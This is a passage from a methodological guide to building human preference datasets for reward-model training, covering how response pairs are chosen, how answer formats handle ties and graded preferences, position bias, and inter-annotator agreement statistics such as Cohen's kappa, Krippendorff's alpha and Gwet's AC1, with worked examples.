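Pairing responses from two models is easy and varies the wording, but the models' habits can be confused with quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, paired responses from Gemma 2 with responses from Mistral, a weaker model, and used them to train a small Llama 3.2 model with DPO. When they always labelled Gemma's response as better, the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chatbot test, fell from 14.2% to 10.3%. When a reward model chose the better response in each of the same pairs, the win rate rose to 20.0%. Gemma's responses contained more emojis, for example, and the trained model picked up such habits. Human annotators may also start to recognise a model by its style. Anyone collecting labels should hide which model wrote each response and check that the stronger model doesn't win almost every time.

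Another option is to reword the prompt for each response. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic, such as asking the model to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. The poet version nearly tripled the number of directions in which the embeddings varied, from 43.7 to 120.2, but the estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. Rewording reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify, although the model could classify fewer responses after rewording.

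Instructions can also create a contrast unrelated to the user's question. If a collector asks for one brief answer and one thorough one, annotators will mostly choose based on length.

### Removing near-duplicates

A collector can also generate more responses than needed and discard those that are too similar. *CommunityBench* (2026), which uses Reddit comments as the candidate responses, first removed near-duplicates. It then favoured comments that were close in meaning to the request but far from those already selected, and rejected any candidate whose embedding similarity to another was 0.8 or more.

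Researchers can't simply copy a cut-off like this from one embedding model to another, because the models use different scales. With the model that Schaeffer and colleagues used, a cut-off of 0.8 would have discarded 20% to 32% of the pairs that express different ideas.

The simplest alternative is edit distance, the number of words you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The near-identical basil responses from the first table are four edits apart in 22 words. But replacing "week" with "month" in "It will keep for about a week" takes one edit and makes the advice wrong. A filter based on edit distance would discard that pair first, and would keep two responses that give the same advice in completely different words.

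Embedding similarity can also be high when only one of two answers is correct. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* describes two answers about linear graphs, which are points joined in a single line. The two answers had a similarity of 0.852, but one defined the term correctly and the other described a closed loop. In the quality ratings from *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 annotators gave the incorrect answer a higher average, 3.92 out of 5 against 3.20. The incorrect answer was also much shorter, so the annotators may have missed the error or cared more about brevity. A similarity filter would have removed this pair, which needed a more expert annotator.

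People also disagree about how similar two responses are. For the same study, eight annotators rated 90 response pairs on a five-point scale, with three annotators per pair. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.606 for similarity of form and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. In 81.5% of comparisons, the meaning ratings were within one point of each other. Annotators repeated their own meaning rating exactly in 19 of 24 cases, so they seem to have applied somewhat different standards for what counts as saying the same thing.

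Embedding similarity correlated only moderately with the average meaning rating (0.417, where 1 is perfect) and had no significant correlation with form. A method that matched the two responses sentence by sentence did better on meaning, at 0.606. Deleting exact copies automatically is therefore reasonable, but a person should look at the remaining pairs before setting a similarity cut-off. They should ask whether a user who followed these answers would do anything differently, which is more useful than asking how similar the answers are.

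### Why the widest gap is not always best

A label changes a reward model very little if the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used this to choose training data. They scored each labelled pair with a model that had already undergone preference training, and kept the 10% with the smallest margin in favour of the chosen response. Training on these pairs beat training on the full dataset in more than two thirds of their tests.

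*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports the opposite, that pairs with small reward margins train poorly. The two studies may conflict because they built their pairs differently. Qi and colleagues selected from pairs that already had labels, and one of their four datasets was based on human votes. In the other study, the researchers generated responses and used reward scores to decide which one won, so a label is more likely to be wrong when the two scores are close. Even in that study, training worked better when the losing response scored about two standard deviations below the average than when it was the lowest-scoring one.

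A model may score two responses about equally even when people clearly prefer one. For example, it might give similar scores to advice to keep basil in a glass of water and advice to keep it in the fridge, while every annotator who knows about basil chooses the water. Such a pair is ideal because the label is reliable and the model can learn from it. The model also scores near-identical responses about equally, but the label for such a pair is close to random. Qi and colleagues' method can't distinguish these two kinds of pair without reliable labels. It also gives the highest rank to pairs where the model prefers the rejected response, and some of those pairs will be mislabelled.

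The strength of the contrast may matter less than what it consists of. Huang and Goyal scored each pair by dividing a measure of the difference in reward by the total difference between the texts:

score = ( 1 / (1 + exp(-m)) - 0.5 ) / ( e + d + 1 )

Here m is the difference in reward, e is the edit distance and d is the difference between the log-probabilities that the untrained model gives the two responses. The score is high when one response is clearly better and little else differs. Across the datasets tested, the score's correlation with improvement on AlpacaEval was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the difference in reward alone. By this reasoning, two basil answers that differ only in "week" and "month" make an excellent pair if the annotator knows which is right. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adds that wide contrasts help largely because they tend to come with a better chosen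 response, and that the quality of the rejected response matters less.

Training on contrived contrasts may also leave a reward model poorly prepared to score ordinary responses, which are often similar. In Huang and Goyal's experiments, Llama 2 improved most when trained on pairs of its own responses, with a win rate of 22.4%, compared with 15.9% for pairs from Gemma 2. Llama 3.2, however, did slightly better with Gemma's pairs than with its own.

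Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that the scores of six leading reward models correlated less strongly with the average ratings when the responses were of similar quality. Part of this drop is a statistical effect, since correlations tend to fall when the ratings vary less. The researchers suspect that developers train these models mostly on responses that differ clearly, but they didn't test this explanation.

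### Running a pilot batch

A small pilot can show which method suits a particular set of prompts. The following procedure draws on the findings above, though none of these studies tested it as a whole.

1. Draw about 200 prompts at random from those the model will actually receive. Keep the easy ones for now, so that the pilot shows how common close pairs are.
2. For each prompt, make one pair by the ordinary method, with two samples from the model in training at its normal temperature. Make a second pair by the method under test, such as negatively correlated sampling or a second model. Record the source of every response and hide it from annotators.
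3. Calculate the edit distance and embedding similarity of each pair, but remove only exact copies. Read 50 or so pairs from across the range, including the most similar ones, and note which contain a difference that would matter to a user. Set a cut-off only if such differences become rare above it.
4. Have at least three annotators judge every pair independently and give a short reason. Someone with the relevant expertise should check the facts in a sample.
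5. Compare the two methods on the share of close pairs. With 200 pairs each, a difference of less than about 9 percentage points could be chance if the share is near 30%. Then read the reasons. If annotators mostly mention length, emojis or an absurd answer, the new method has made the task easier without producing a useful contrast.
6. Score the pairs with the current reward model, if there is one. Look for a method that produces many pairs on which annotators agree and the model is unsure or wrong.
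7. Keep some ordinary pairs in the main collection even if the new method wins. The Community Alignment team included one ordinary response in the first set of four in each conversation. Set aside a random sample of ordinary pairs for testing the reward model, so that its measured accuracy reflects the responses it will have to score.

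## Choosing the answer options: forced choice, ties or degrees of preference

Some close pairs will reach the annotators however carefully a collector chooses the responses. The recorded label then depends on which answers the annotators can give. Someone who sees no difference between the "trim" and "cut" responses will record a tie if the interface allows ties, a slight preference if it offers only degrees of preference, and an outright winner if it forces a choice.

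### The formats in use

The simplest format is a forced choice between two responses. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used it in a labelling experiment. Participants read a conversation, saw two AI responses side by side and selected the better one.

Many collectors add a tie option. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), 12 students and researchers compared pairs of chatbot responses that had the same advertisement in different places, and answered six questions about each pair with "Version A", "Version B" or "Tie". *MultiWorldBench* (2026), which compares AI systems that generate views of a shared virtual world, has a fourth option, "Cannot Judge". Chatbot Arena's fourth option is "both are bad". These extra options are useful because the collector should respond differently to each. A pair that the annotator can't judge should go to someone with more expertise, while a pair of bad responses points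 to a problem with the model or the prompt. If a tie is the only alternative to picking a response, the collector can't distinguish either case from two equally good answers.

With graded scales, annotators also record how strongly they prefer a response. The scale in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has five points, with "about the same" in the middle. MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 pairs, each judged by two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowdworkers. Its labels include clear preferences, slight preferences and ties. *ResponseRank* (2025), which left out pairs with very long texts, reports that 26% of the individual labels were ties.

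Other graded scales, such as the six grades of HelpSteer2-Preference, have no middle option. Its annotators could answer "Neither response is valid" if both responses were too bad to be worth comparing, and could skip tasks they were unable to rate. Skipped and rejected tasks left some pairs (under 10%) with fewer than three usable labels.

*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) used a slider from 1 (response A is much better) to 8 (response B is much better). Annotators who thought the responses were tied had to pick 4 or 5. But 4 also meant a slight preference for A and 5 a slight preference for B, so the data don't distinguish ties from slight preferences. Annotators who didn't know the topic could do some light research or skip the task.

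For an annotator who sees no difference between two good responses, the formats work out as follows.

| Format | Likely answer | What goes into the data |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Either response | A winner |
| Two options and a tie | Tie | A tie |
| Five grades with a middle | About the same | A tie |
| Six grades without a middle | "Slightly better" for either response | A slight preference |
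| Eight-point slider | 4 or 5 | A slight preference |

### Should annotators have to choose?

Wang and colleagues left a tie option out of HelpSteer2-Preference to discourage annotators from staying neutral and make them look closely at even minor differences. That effect is plausible, but they report no comparison with a version that offered a tie, so it is unclear whether annotators read more closely as a result.

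Another argument for forcing a choice is statistical. Even when the quality gap is small, an annotator who has to choose picks the better response slightly more often than not. A "tie" answer doesn't record which way they were leaning. These leanings may carry little information, though. Llama 2's annotators had to pick a winner even when they were unsure, and Meta's reward models predicted those unsure choices only slightly better than chance.

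The main argument against forcing a choice is that guesses are recorded as preferences. Suppose 100 people judge a pair, of whom 20 see that response A is better and 80 can't tell. With a tie button, the result is 20 votes for A and 80 ties. Without one, the 80 have to guess, and the result is about 60 votes for A and 40 for B, the same as if 60 people firmly preferred A and 40 firmly preferred B.

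Forcing a choice doesn't eliminate ties either. Wang and colleagues' annotators couldn't answer "equal", but their labels still averaged zero for 22% of the pairs. These ties appear only in the averages, so anyone who collects only one label per pair would never see them.

Ties are informative. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties were more common when the remaining votes split more evenly (a correlation of -0.575 between the tie rate and the winning margin). Where the margin was smallest, the median tie rate was 21.1%. Tang and colleagues found almost no such relationship on Chatbot Arena, but they judged closeness by the difference between the two models' overall ratings, which is a poor guide to any particular pair of responses.

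Llama 2's format is a reasonable compromise. Annotators must choose one response but can then mark the difference as negligible, so the collector records both the preference and any doubt about it, and can decide later what to do with the doubtful labels.

### Do comparisons find differences that ratings miss?

Ratings can produce a tie even when the annotator prefers one response, for example when both get a 3 out of 5. Bansal and colleagues collected human ratings out of seven and, independently, direct comparisons for the same 500 pairs of responses. The ratings implied a tie for 40.8% of the pairs, while the direct comparisons produced ties for 30.9%.

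The best-known result of that study is that the two methods disagree about 60% of the time. (The text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but the tables have these figures the other way round.) Most of the disagreements involve a tie on one side:

| Ratings imply | Direct comparison gives | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A tie | A tie | 13.3% |
| A tie | A winner | 27.5% |
| A winner | A tie | 17.5% |
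| A winner | The same winner | 27.3% |
| A winner | The other response | 14.2% |

Only one pair in seven had opposite winners. The 60% also needs a baseline, since annotators disagree with each other even when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured this for comparisons by matching one annotator's answer against the majority of three others, with half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1% (13.3 + 27.3, plus half of 27.5 + 17.5), so changing the format altered the answer about as often as changing the annotator did. This comparison is rough, because labels that combine several people's answers are more stable than one person's, and the format could still have its own effect, but the 60% is not good evidence that ratings and comparisons measure different things.

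Ratings and comparisons match much more closely in HelpSteer2-Preference. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores correlates at 0.90 with the preference between them, probably in part because the same annotators rated both responses immediately before comparing them. Preferences were consistent in 45.5% of equally rated pairs, which Wang and colleagues take as support for their view that comparisons allow finer distinctions than a five-point scale.

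Some of that 45.5% could be coincidence, though. Suppose annotators see no difference and pick one of the two "slightly better" grades at random. Three annotators will all pick the same one 25% of the time, and the pair will then appear to have a consistent winner. Keeping only the three closest labels, as Wang and colleagues did, makes such coincidences more common. With four annotators, at least three will match 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always will. The share of pairs with a real but unrated difference could therefore be much lower than 45.5%.

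An experiment with an AI judge avoids this problem because it had a reference preference to check against. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge assessed 7,000 pairs, both by scoring each response separately and by comparing the two directly. The scores tied for 59.8% of the pairs, and the direct comparisons for only 3.9%. For the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference favoured one response, direct comparison picked the response the reference favoured 78.5% of the time. Most of the differences it found in these pairs were therefore real, though people may not behave the same way.

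### What people do when there is no difference

An answer format that picks up small differences may also lead annotators to report differences that don't exist. An identical-pair check tests for this by showing annotators the same item twice as if it were two different items.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop to test whether the smell of clothes affected people's choices. Smell had no effect, but they found a strong effect of position when they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may be in the habit of looking at everything before choosing,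 which would favour the items they see last.

Philosophers still argue over what the experiment shows about self-knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the shoppers were wrong about what caused their decision, which is different from being wrong about the decision process itself. This dispute hardly matters to anyone collecting preference labels, because on either view the shoppers' choices followed position, and asking for their reasons didn't reveal that.

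The shoppers may have named a winner because the question implied that there was one. Food researchers have tested this by adding a "no preference" option, and most people still state a preference. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave pairs of identical samples to more than 2,000 consumers over several experiments. With potato chips, only about 30% answered "no preference", and the option's position on the form made no difference. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, gave identical grapefruit juices to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese. "No preference" made up 24% of the Americans' answers and 9% of the Japanese participants'.

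Sensory scientists attribute this to hidden demand characteristics, which are unspoken cues in a test that suggest what kind of answer the researcher wants. People who are handed two cups and asked which they prefer tend to assume that the cups differ.

The number of tie options also affects how often people choose a tie. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three versions of "no preference" instead of one, the share of people choosing any of them rose to as much as 60%. A labelling interface with "both good", "both bad" and "can't tell" may therefore produce more ties than one with a single tie button, even for the same pairs and annotators, so tie rates from the two interfaces are not directly comparable.

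*Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) found that rating scales slightly reduced false preferences in tests with chips, orange juice and cookies. A six-point scale worked best, which the researchers attribute to its having fewer categories. Someone who picks points at random will give two samples the same rating one time in six on a six-point scale, but only one time in nine on a nine-point scale. For the same reason, a coarser scale also hides small real differences.

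### The identicality norm

If most people state a preference between identical products, anyone collecting preference data needs to know how many would do so before interpreting a result. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) describes a baseline for this, the identicality norm, which is the proportion of people expected to state a preference between identical samples in a given product category.

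Suppose the norm for potato chips is 70%. If 100 people taste identical chips in balanced order, about 35 should choose each sample and 30 should have no preference. If 100 people then taste two different recipes and split 45, 45 and 10, far fewer than expected have no preference. This suggests, without a repeat tasting, that there are two groups with opposite tastes. Counting only the votes for each recipe would make the tie look like indifference.

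The norm has to come from a large sample. If 15 out of 50 people answer "no preference", the true rate could be from about 17% to 43%. Christensen and colleagues show that an earlier statistical test gives too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample, and they identify two better tests for the sample sizes researchers usually have. Norms also differ between countries, so a norm from one group may be wrong for another.

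Researchers can instead use identical pairs to screen out unreliable participants, but Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) warn in *Paired Preference Tests* that this greatly reduces the sample. In *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014) report that such screening tends to leave only 20–35% of participants. When they used unusual instructions and questions designed to reverse the hidden suggestion, 80–90% remained. Most people who failed the ordinary check were evidently capable of passing it, and had been responding to how the researchers asked the question.

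### How far this applies to text

The percentages from food tests probably don't carry over to text. People can't taste two chips at once, and two chips from the same bag are never exactly alike, whereas an annotator can compare two texts side by side and see that they match word for word. In the similarity ratings described earlier, people almost always recognised identical responses. If annotators had a tie button, most would probably use it for exact copies.

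Near-identical pairs are more like the food tests, because the annotator can see that the texts differ and may feel obliged to find a reason to prefer one. The pressure to choose may also be stronger if annotators suspect that too many ties will make them look lazy.

There is some evidence that people will justify a preference they never had when comparing texts. In Wu's experiment, 50 participants explained their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants did not notice the switch in 91% of the 200 cases. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the "specific and accurate information" in the rejected response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet.

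The original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary. Participants couldn't see the two responses together on the second page, and some of their explanations matched the response they had actually chosen. The experiment didn't use identical pairs, so it doesn't provide a false-preference rate for text. But it does show that a fluent written reason is weak evidence of a real preference.

Collectors who want a baseline will have to measure their own. They could mix two kinds of pair into the ordinary work:

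- **Exact copies.** If the format has a tie, these show whether annotators are willing to use it. If it doesn't, any lean towards one side is position bias, since nothing else differs.
- **Trivial rewordings**, such as "trim" and "cut". These show how often annotators name a winner when the difference shouldn't matter to a user. Someone should read each pair first to make sure of that.

With 200 judgements of one kind, the margin of error on the rate is at most about 7 percentage points. The instructions should say that some pairs may not differ meaningfully and that "tie" is an acceptable answer. Xia and colleagues' results suggest that wording can matter a lot, though nobody seems to have tested this for response pairs.

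### Which format suits which purpose

For training a reward model, the best default is to have annotators choose the better response and then grade how much better it is, with a lowest grade such as "negligibly better / unsure". In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the researchers found that people often failed to repeat their "slightly better" choices, so they built and tested their reward model on only the 291 clear preferences out of 821 judgements. Without grades, they could not have told which judgements to drop.

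A tie button gives a fairer picture than a forced choice of which of two models people like better. Suppose model A wins 40 of 100 comparisons, model B wins 30 and 30 are ties. A's win rate is 57% if the analyst drops the ties and 55% if each tie counts as half a win for both models. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader also needs to know the number of ties, which a forced choice would have hidden. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* finds that leaving ties out generally makes differences between models look easier to detect than they are.

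A pilot batch needs the most detailed options because its purpose is to find problems with the pairs. Annotators should be able to choose "equally good", "both bad" or "cannot judge" as separate answers, and should give a short written reason. "Skip" and "both bad" are still worth keeping in the main collection. Without them, an annotator who doesn't know whether basil belongs in the fridge has to guess which response is better.

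Forced choice without grades makes sense when many people will judge the same pair, as in a test of whether a small change to a model has any effect. Random guesses then roughly cancel out, and even a 55–45 preference can be detected after several hundred judgements. If each pair gets only one label, there are no other judgements of that pair to offset a random guess.

Separate ratings are the right choice if the collector needs to know whether responses are good enough to use, because a comparison can't show that the winner is bad. A collector can also gather both ratings and comparisons, as Wang and colleagues did to compare reward models trained on each, but this takes more work per pair.

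### Randomizing the order

Whatever the format, annotators who see no difference still have to choose an answer, and they may choose based on position. The food tests don't always find this effect. Hasegawa and colleagues saw no clear effect of position, but still recommend balancing it because other studies have found one. The stocking experiment shows how large the effect can be.

If annotators tend to favour one side when a pair is too close to call, a fixed order can make one model look better than it is. Suppose that two models are equally good, that 30% of their pairs are too close to call, and that annotators choose the right-hand response in 80% of those. A model whose responses are always on the right wins 59% of all comparisons (half of the other 70%, plus 80% of the 30%). With a random order, it wins 50%.

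In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have supplied the second response more often. The separate helpfulness scores also tend to be higher for the second response. This fits the stronger-model explanation but doesn't prove it, because annotators may also have rated the second response last. Randomizing the order of the responses would have ruled out the stronger-model explanation.

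Each annotator needs their own random response order. Suppose two people have no preference between two similar responses, but both choose the one in the same position 80% of the time. They will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) if they see the responses in the same order, but only 32% of the time if they see them in opposite orders.

When responses on a graded scale have swapped sides, the collector also has to convert the scores back before combining them. A 3 on Lambert's slider becomes a 6 (9 minus the score), and a -2 on the HelpSteer2-Preference scale becomes a +2. Randomizing the sides is especially important for sliders with no midpoint, because an annotator who always picks 4 for a tie records every tie as a preference for the response on the left.

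Randomizing the order of the two responses stops an annotator's habit of picking one side from favouring one model, but it doesn't make the individual labels more accurate. The collector should therefore store the order in which each annotator saw the responses in each pair. If one side wins more often than the other, mainly among the "slightly better" labels, many of those labels are probably guesses.

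## Measuring agreement between annotators

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs and can answer A, B or tie. Counting every combination of answers gives a table like this one, which is invented:

| | Annotator 2: A | Annotator 2: tie | Annotator 2: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: A | 30 | 8 | 7 | 45 |
| Annotator 1: tie | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Annotator 1: B | 6 | 7 | 22 | 35 |
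| Total | 42 | 23 | 35 | 100 |

A collector could truthfully report the agreement in this table as 60%, 80%, 0.38, 0.49 or 0.59, depending only on the formula and how ties are treated.

### Percentage agreement

Percentage agreement, the simple measure used so far, counts the matching labels, which lie on the table's diagonal:

agreement = (30 + 8 + 22) / 100 = 60%

When more than two annotators label the same pair of responses, the analyst compares every two annotators and averages the results. If three annotators vote A, A and B, only one of the three comparisons is a match, so agreement is 33%. Measuring agreement with the majority instead gives 67%, because two of the three voted A. Agreement with the majority is almost always the higher figure. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports both kinds of figure for the same set of human votes, which included ties. Two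 people agreed with each other 63% of the time, and one person agreed with the majority 81% of the time.

Percentage agreement also depends on what counts as one judgement. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) had two annotators mark which of four candidate replies were acceptable. The annotators agreed on 87.7% of the individual replies but on only 62.0% of the complete sets of four. When annotators rank several responses, agreement similarly depends on whether an analyst compares whole rankings or every pair within them.

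### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who never read the responses would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures how far two particular people exceed that level. It takes each person's own rates as given. Annotator 1 chose A for 45% of the pairs and annotator 2 for 42%, so if they had labelled independently, both would have chosen A for 0.45 × 0.42 = 18.9% of them. Adding the same product for ties and for B gives the expected agreement:

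expected agreement = 0.45 × 0.42 + 0.20 × 0.23 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.3575

kappa = (observed agreement - expected agreement) / (1 - expected agreement)

kappa = (0.60 - 0.3575) / (1 - 0.3575) = 0.38

The annotators therefore achieved 38% of the agreement possible beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected from independent labelling, and negative when they agree less often. The same formula measures self-agreement if both sets of labels come from one person.

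### Weighted kappa

Kappa treats all disagreements alike, although an annotator who answers "tie" is closer to one who answers "A" than an annotator who answers "B" is. Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement its own penalty:

weighted kappa = 1 - (observed penalty / expected penalty)

With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the labels. If A against B counts as 1, a tie against either winner is half as far apart and counts as 0.25. In the table, 27 pairs have a tie from one annotator and a winner from the other, and 13 have opposite winners:

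observed penalty = (27 × 0.25 + 13 × 1) / 100 = 0.1975

If the annotators labelled independently at the same rates, they would produce 33.8 near misses and 30.45 opposite winners, for an expected penalty of 0.389. Weighted kappa is 1 - 0.1975/0.389 = 0.49.

The result rises from 0.38 to 0.49 because near misses made up 68% of the annotators' disagreements, but would make up only 53% if the annotators labelled independently. Leniency alone doesn't explain the rise, since the lenient penalty applies to the expected disagreements too. If contradictions had made up a larger share of the disagreements than chance predicts, weighting would have lowered the result.

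Quadratic weights can mislead on a scale of preference strength. On the six-grade scale of HelpSteer2-Preference, "slightly better" is -1 for response 1 and +1 for response 2. Quadratic weights penalize this disagreement as much as one between "slightly better" (-1) and "much better" (-3) for the same response, because both pairs are two points apart. But most trainers keep only the winner, so the first disagreement reverses the training label and the second leaves it unchanged. Reports of weighted kappa for graded preferences should therefore include how often annotators picked the same winner.

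### Fleiss' kappa

Many collectors have more than two annotators, with different people labelling different pairs. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, measures how well any two members of such a group agree. For each pair, it takes the share of possible comparisons between annotators that match:

agreement on one pair = ( a(a - 1) + t(t - 1) + b(b - 1) ) / ( n(n - 1) )

Here a, t and b are the numbers of annotators who chose A, tie and B, and n is their total. If four annotators vote A, A, A and B, the result is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5. The analyst averages this over all response pairs and puts the average into the kappa formula. In Fleiss' kappa, the expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all votes.

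In the worked table, the combined shares are 43.5% A, 21.5% ties and 35% B. Expected agreement is 0.358 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.38, the same as Cohen's kappa to two decimal places. The measures differ more when annotators have different habits. For example, one annotator might pick the left-hand response 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, with the two agreeing on 60% of pairs. Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own rates, which give an expected agreement of 42% and a kappa of 0.31. Fleiss' kappa uses their combined rates, 50% for each side, which give an expected agreement of 50% and a kappa of 0.20. Cohen's kappa is higher because the annotators' opposite biases lower its expected agreement.

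In its usual form, Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels on every pair. It doesn't need the same people each time.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, designed a measure that also works when the number of labels varies:

alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two labels on the same pair. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha therefore measures how much more alike labels are when they concern the same pair. It excludes only pairs with a single label, so the number of labels can vary from pair to pair.

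The analyst chooses how to measure the difference between two labels. For unordered labels, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numbers, it is usually the squared difference. In the worked table, treating the labels as unordered gives an alpha of 0.38. Coding A, tie and B as -1, 0 and 1 and using squared differences gives 0.49. Both values are close to the corresponding versions of Cohen's kappa.

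Krippendorff's alpha combines the annotators' rates as Fleiss' kappa does, with a small correction for sample size, so it is not the same measure as Cohen's kappa, even when two annotators label everything. James (2026) mistakenly states that the two are equal in that case in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, found almost no difference between alpha and Fleiss' kappa in 81 simulated situations with complete data.

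In three of their simulations, Zapf and colleagues deleted half the labels at random. Krippendorff's alpha stayed within 1% of the true value on average, but Fleiss' kappa came out 24% to 26% too low because their analysis had to discard every item with a missing label. With five annotators and half the labels gone, only about 3 items in 100 would still have all five labels.

### Did HelpSteer2 choose the right measure?

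*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset of ratings on which HelpSteer2-Preference builds. About 1,000 annotators worked on it, and three to five of them rated each response from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness. The team measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, reasonably treating a disagreement between 0 and 4 as much more serious than one between 0 and 1. They preferred Cohen's kappa to alpha or Fleiss' kappa because, with so many annotators, the same people rarely rated a common set of items.

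Krippendorff's alpha is a better choice than Cohen's kappa when different people label different items. Cohen's kappa depends on how often two particular people use each label, so those two people must have many items in common. Alpha only requires each item to have at least two labels, whoever gave them. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which matches agreement measures to study designs, recommends Cohen's kappa only when two fixed raters label every item, and alpha when the number of labels per item varies.

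The published values may still be close to what alpha would have given. One way to apply Cohen's kappa to 1,000 people is to assign one label on each response to "annotator 1" and another to "annotator 2". If the assignment is arbitrary, both imaginary annotators will use each label at nearly the same rate, and the result will be close to alpha with squared differences, though it won't describe agreement between any two real people. The team also kept only the three labels closest to one another, which raises agreement under any of these measures.

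Alpha counts each item in proportion to its number of labels, which pulls the result down when disputed items get extra labels. HelpSteer2, for example, added two annotators whenever the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness. Using only the first three labels on each response avoids this problem. Alpha can also come out too high if annotators skip the pairs they find hardest, because the remaining labels will agree more than a full set would have. The simulations by Zapf and colleagues don't cover that case because they deleted labels at random.

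### When one answer is very common

Kappa can be close to zero even though annotators almost always agree. In *PairPref*, which tests whether AI assistants know when to set a user's remembered preference aside, the two annotators also checked whether the user's request was natural and answerable in each of 400 situations. One annotator accepted 397 and the other 394. The first annotator's three rejections were all different from the second's six, so they agreed on 391 situations, or 97.75%. Expected agreement was even higher:

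expected agreement = (397/400) × (394/400) + (3/400) × (6/400) = 97.77%

Kappa is therefore -0.010. The annotators agreed that nearly all the requests were fine, but their answers don't show that they could recognise a bad one. They made only nine rejections in total, too few to say much about whether they could.

Lu and colleagues report two more extreme cases from the same exercise. On a different question, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, which gives 99.5% agreement and a kappa of exactly 0. On a third question, both accepted all the items. Expected agreement was 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined. Kappa would also be undefined in an identical-pair check where both annotators correctly answer "tie" every time.

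The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative for such data. It has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement:

expected agreement = ( qA(1 - qA) + qtie(1 - qtie) + qB(1 - qB) ) / (k - 1)

Here the q's are the combined shares of the labels and k is the number of options. With two equally common labels, the expected agreement is 50%, the same as kappa's. If the labels split 90% to 10%, kappa's expected agreement is 82% and AC1's is 18%. AC1 therefore stays close to the percentage agreement when one label dominates. AC1 is 0.41 for the worked table, where the labels are fairly even, and 0.98 for the request question in *PairPref*.

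*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how to calibrate AI judges, reports a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846 for a yes-or-no question that its human annotators answered "yes" 11.8% of the time. These figures imply that the percentage agreement was about 88%.

Neither value is wrong, but someone who looks only at AC1 can miss a problem that shows up in kappa. Two annotators who say "yes" to almost everything without reading will get a high AC1. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, and that the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", don't apply to AC1. *ragR* (2026), on software for evaluating AI systems that answer questions from documents, treats the two as complementary and reports both.

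A more direct approach is to calculate agreement for the rare label alone:

agreement on ties = 2 × (pairs both called a tie) / (annotator 1's ties + annotator 2's ties)

In the worked table this is 16/43, or 37%, compared with about 21% if the annotators labelled independently. The same calculation gives 69% for A and 63% for B, so these annotators agree much less about which pairs are ties than about which response wins. For the rejections in *PairPref* the figure is 0%, which shows the problem more clearly than either coefficient does.

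### What each measure can handle

| Measure | More than two annotators | Missing labels | Ordered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Yes, by averaging over every two annotators | Yes, using pairs with at least two labels | No |
| Cohen's kappa | No | No | No |
| Weighted kappa | No | No | Yes |
| Fleiss' kappa | Yes, with the same number of labels per pair | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
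| Gwet's AC1 | Yes | Yes | No, but a weighted version called AC2 does |

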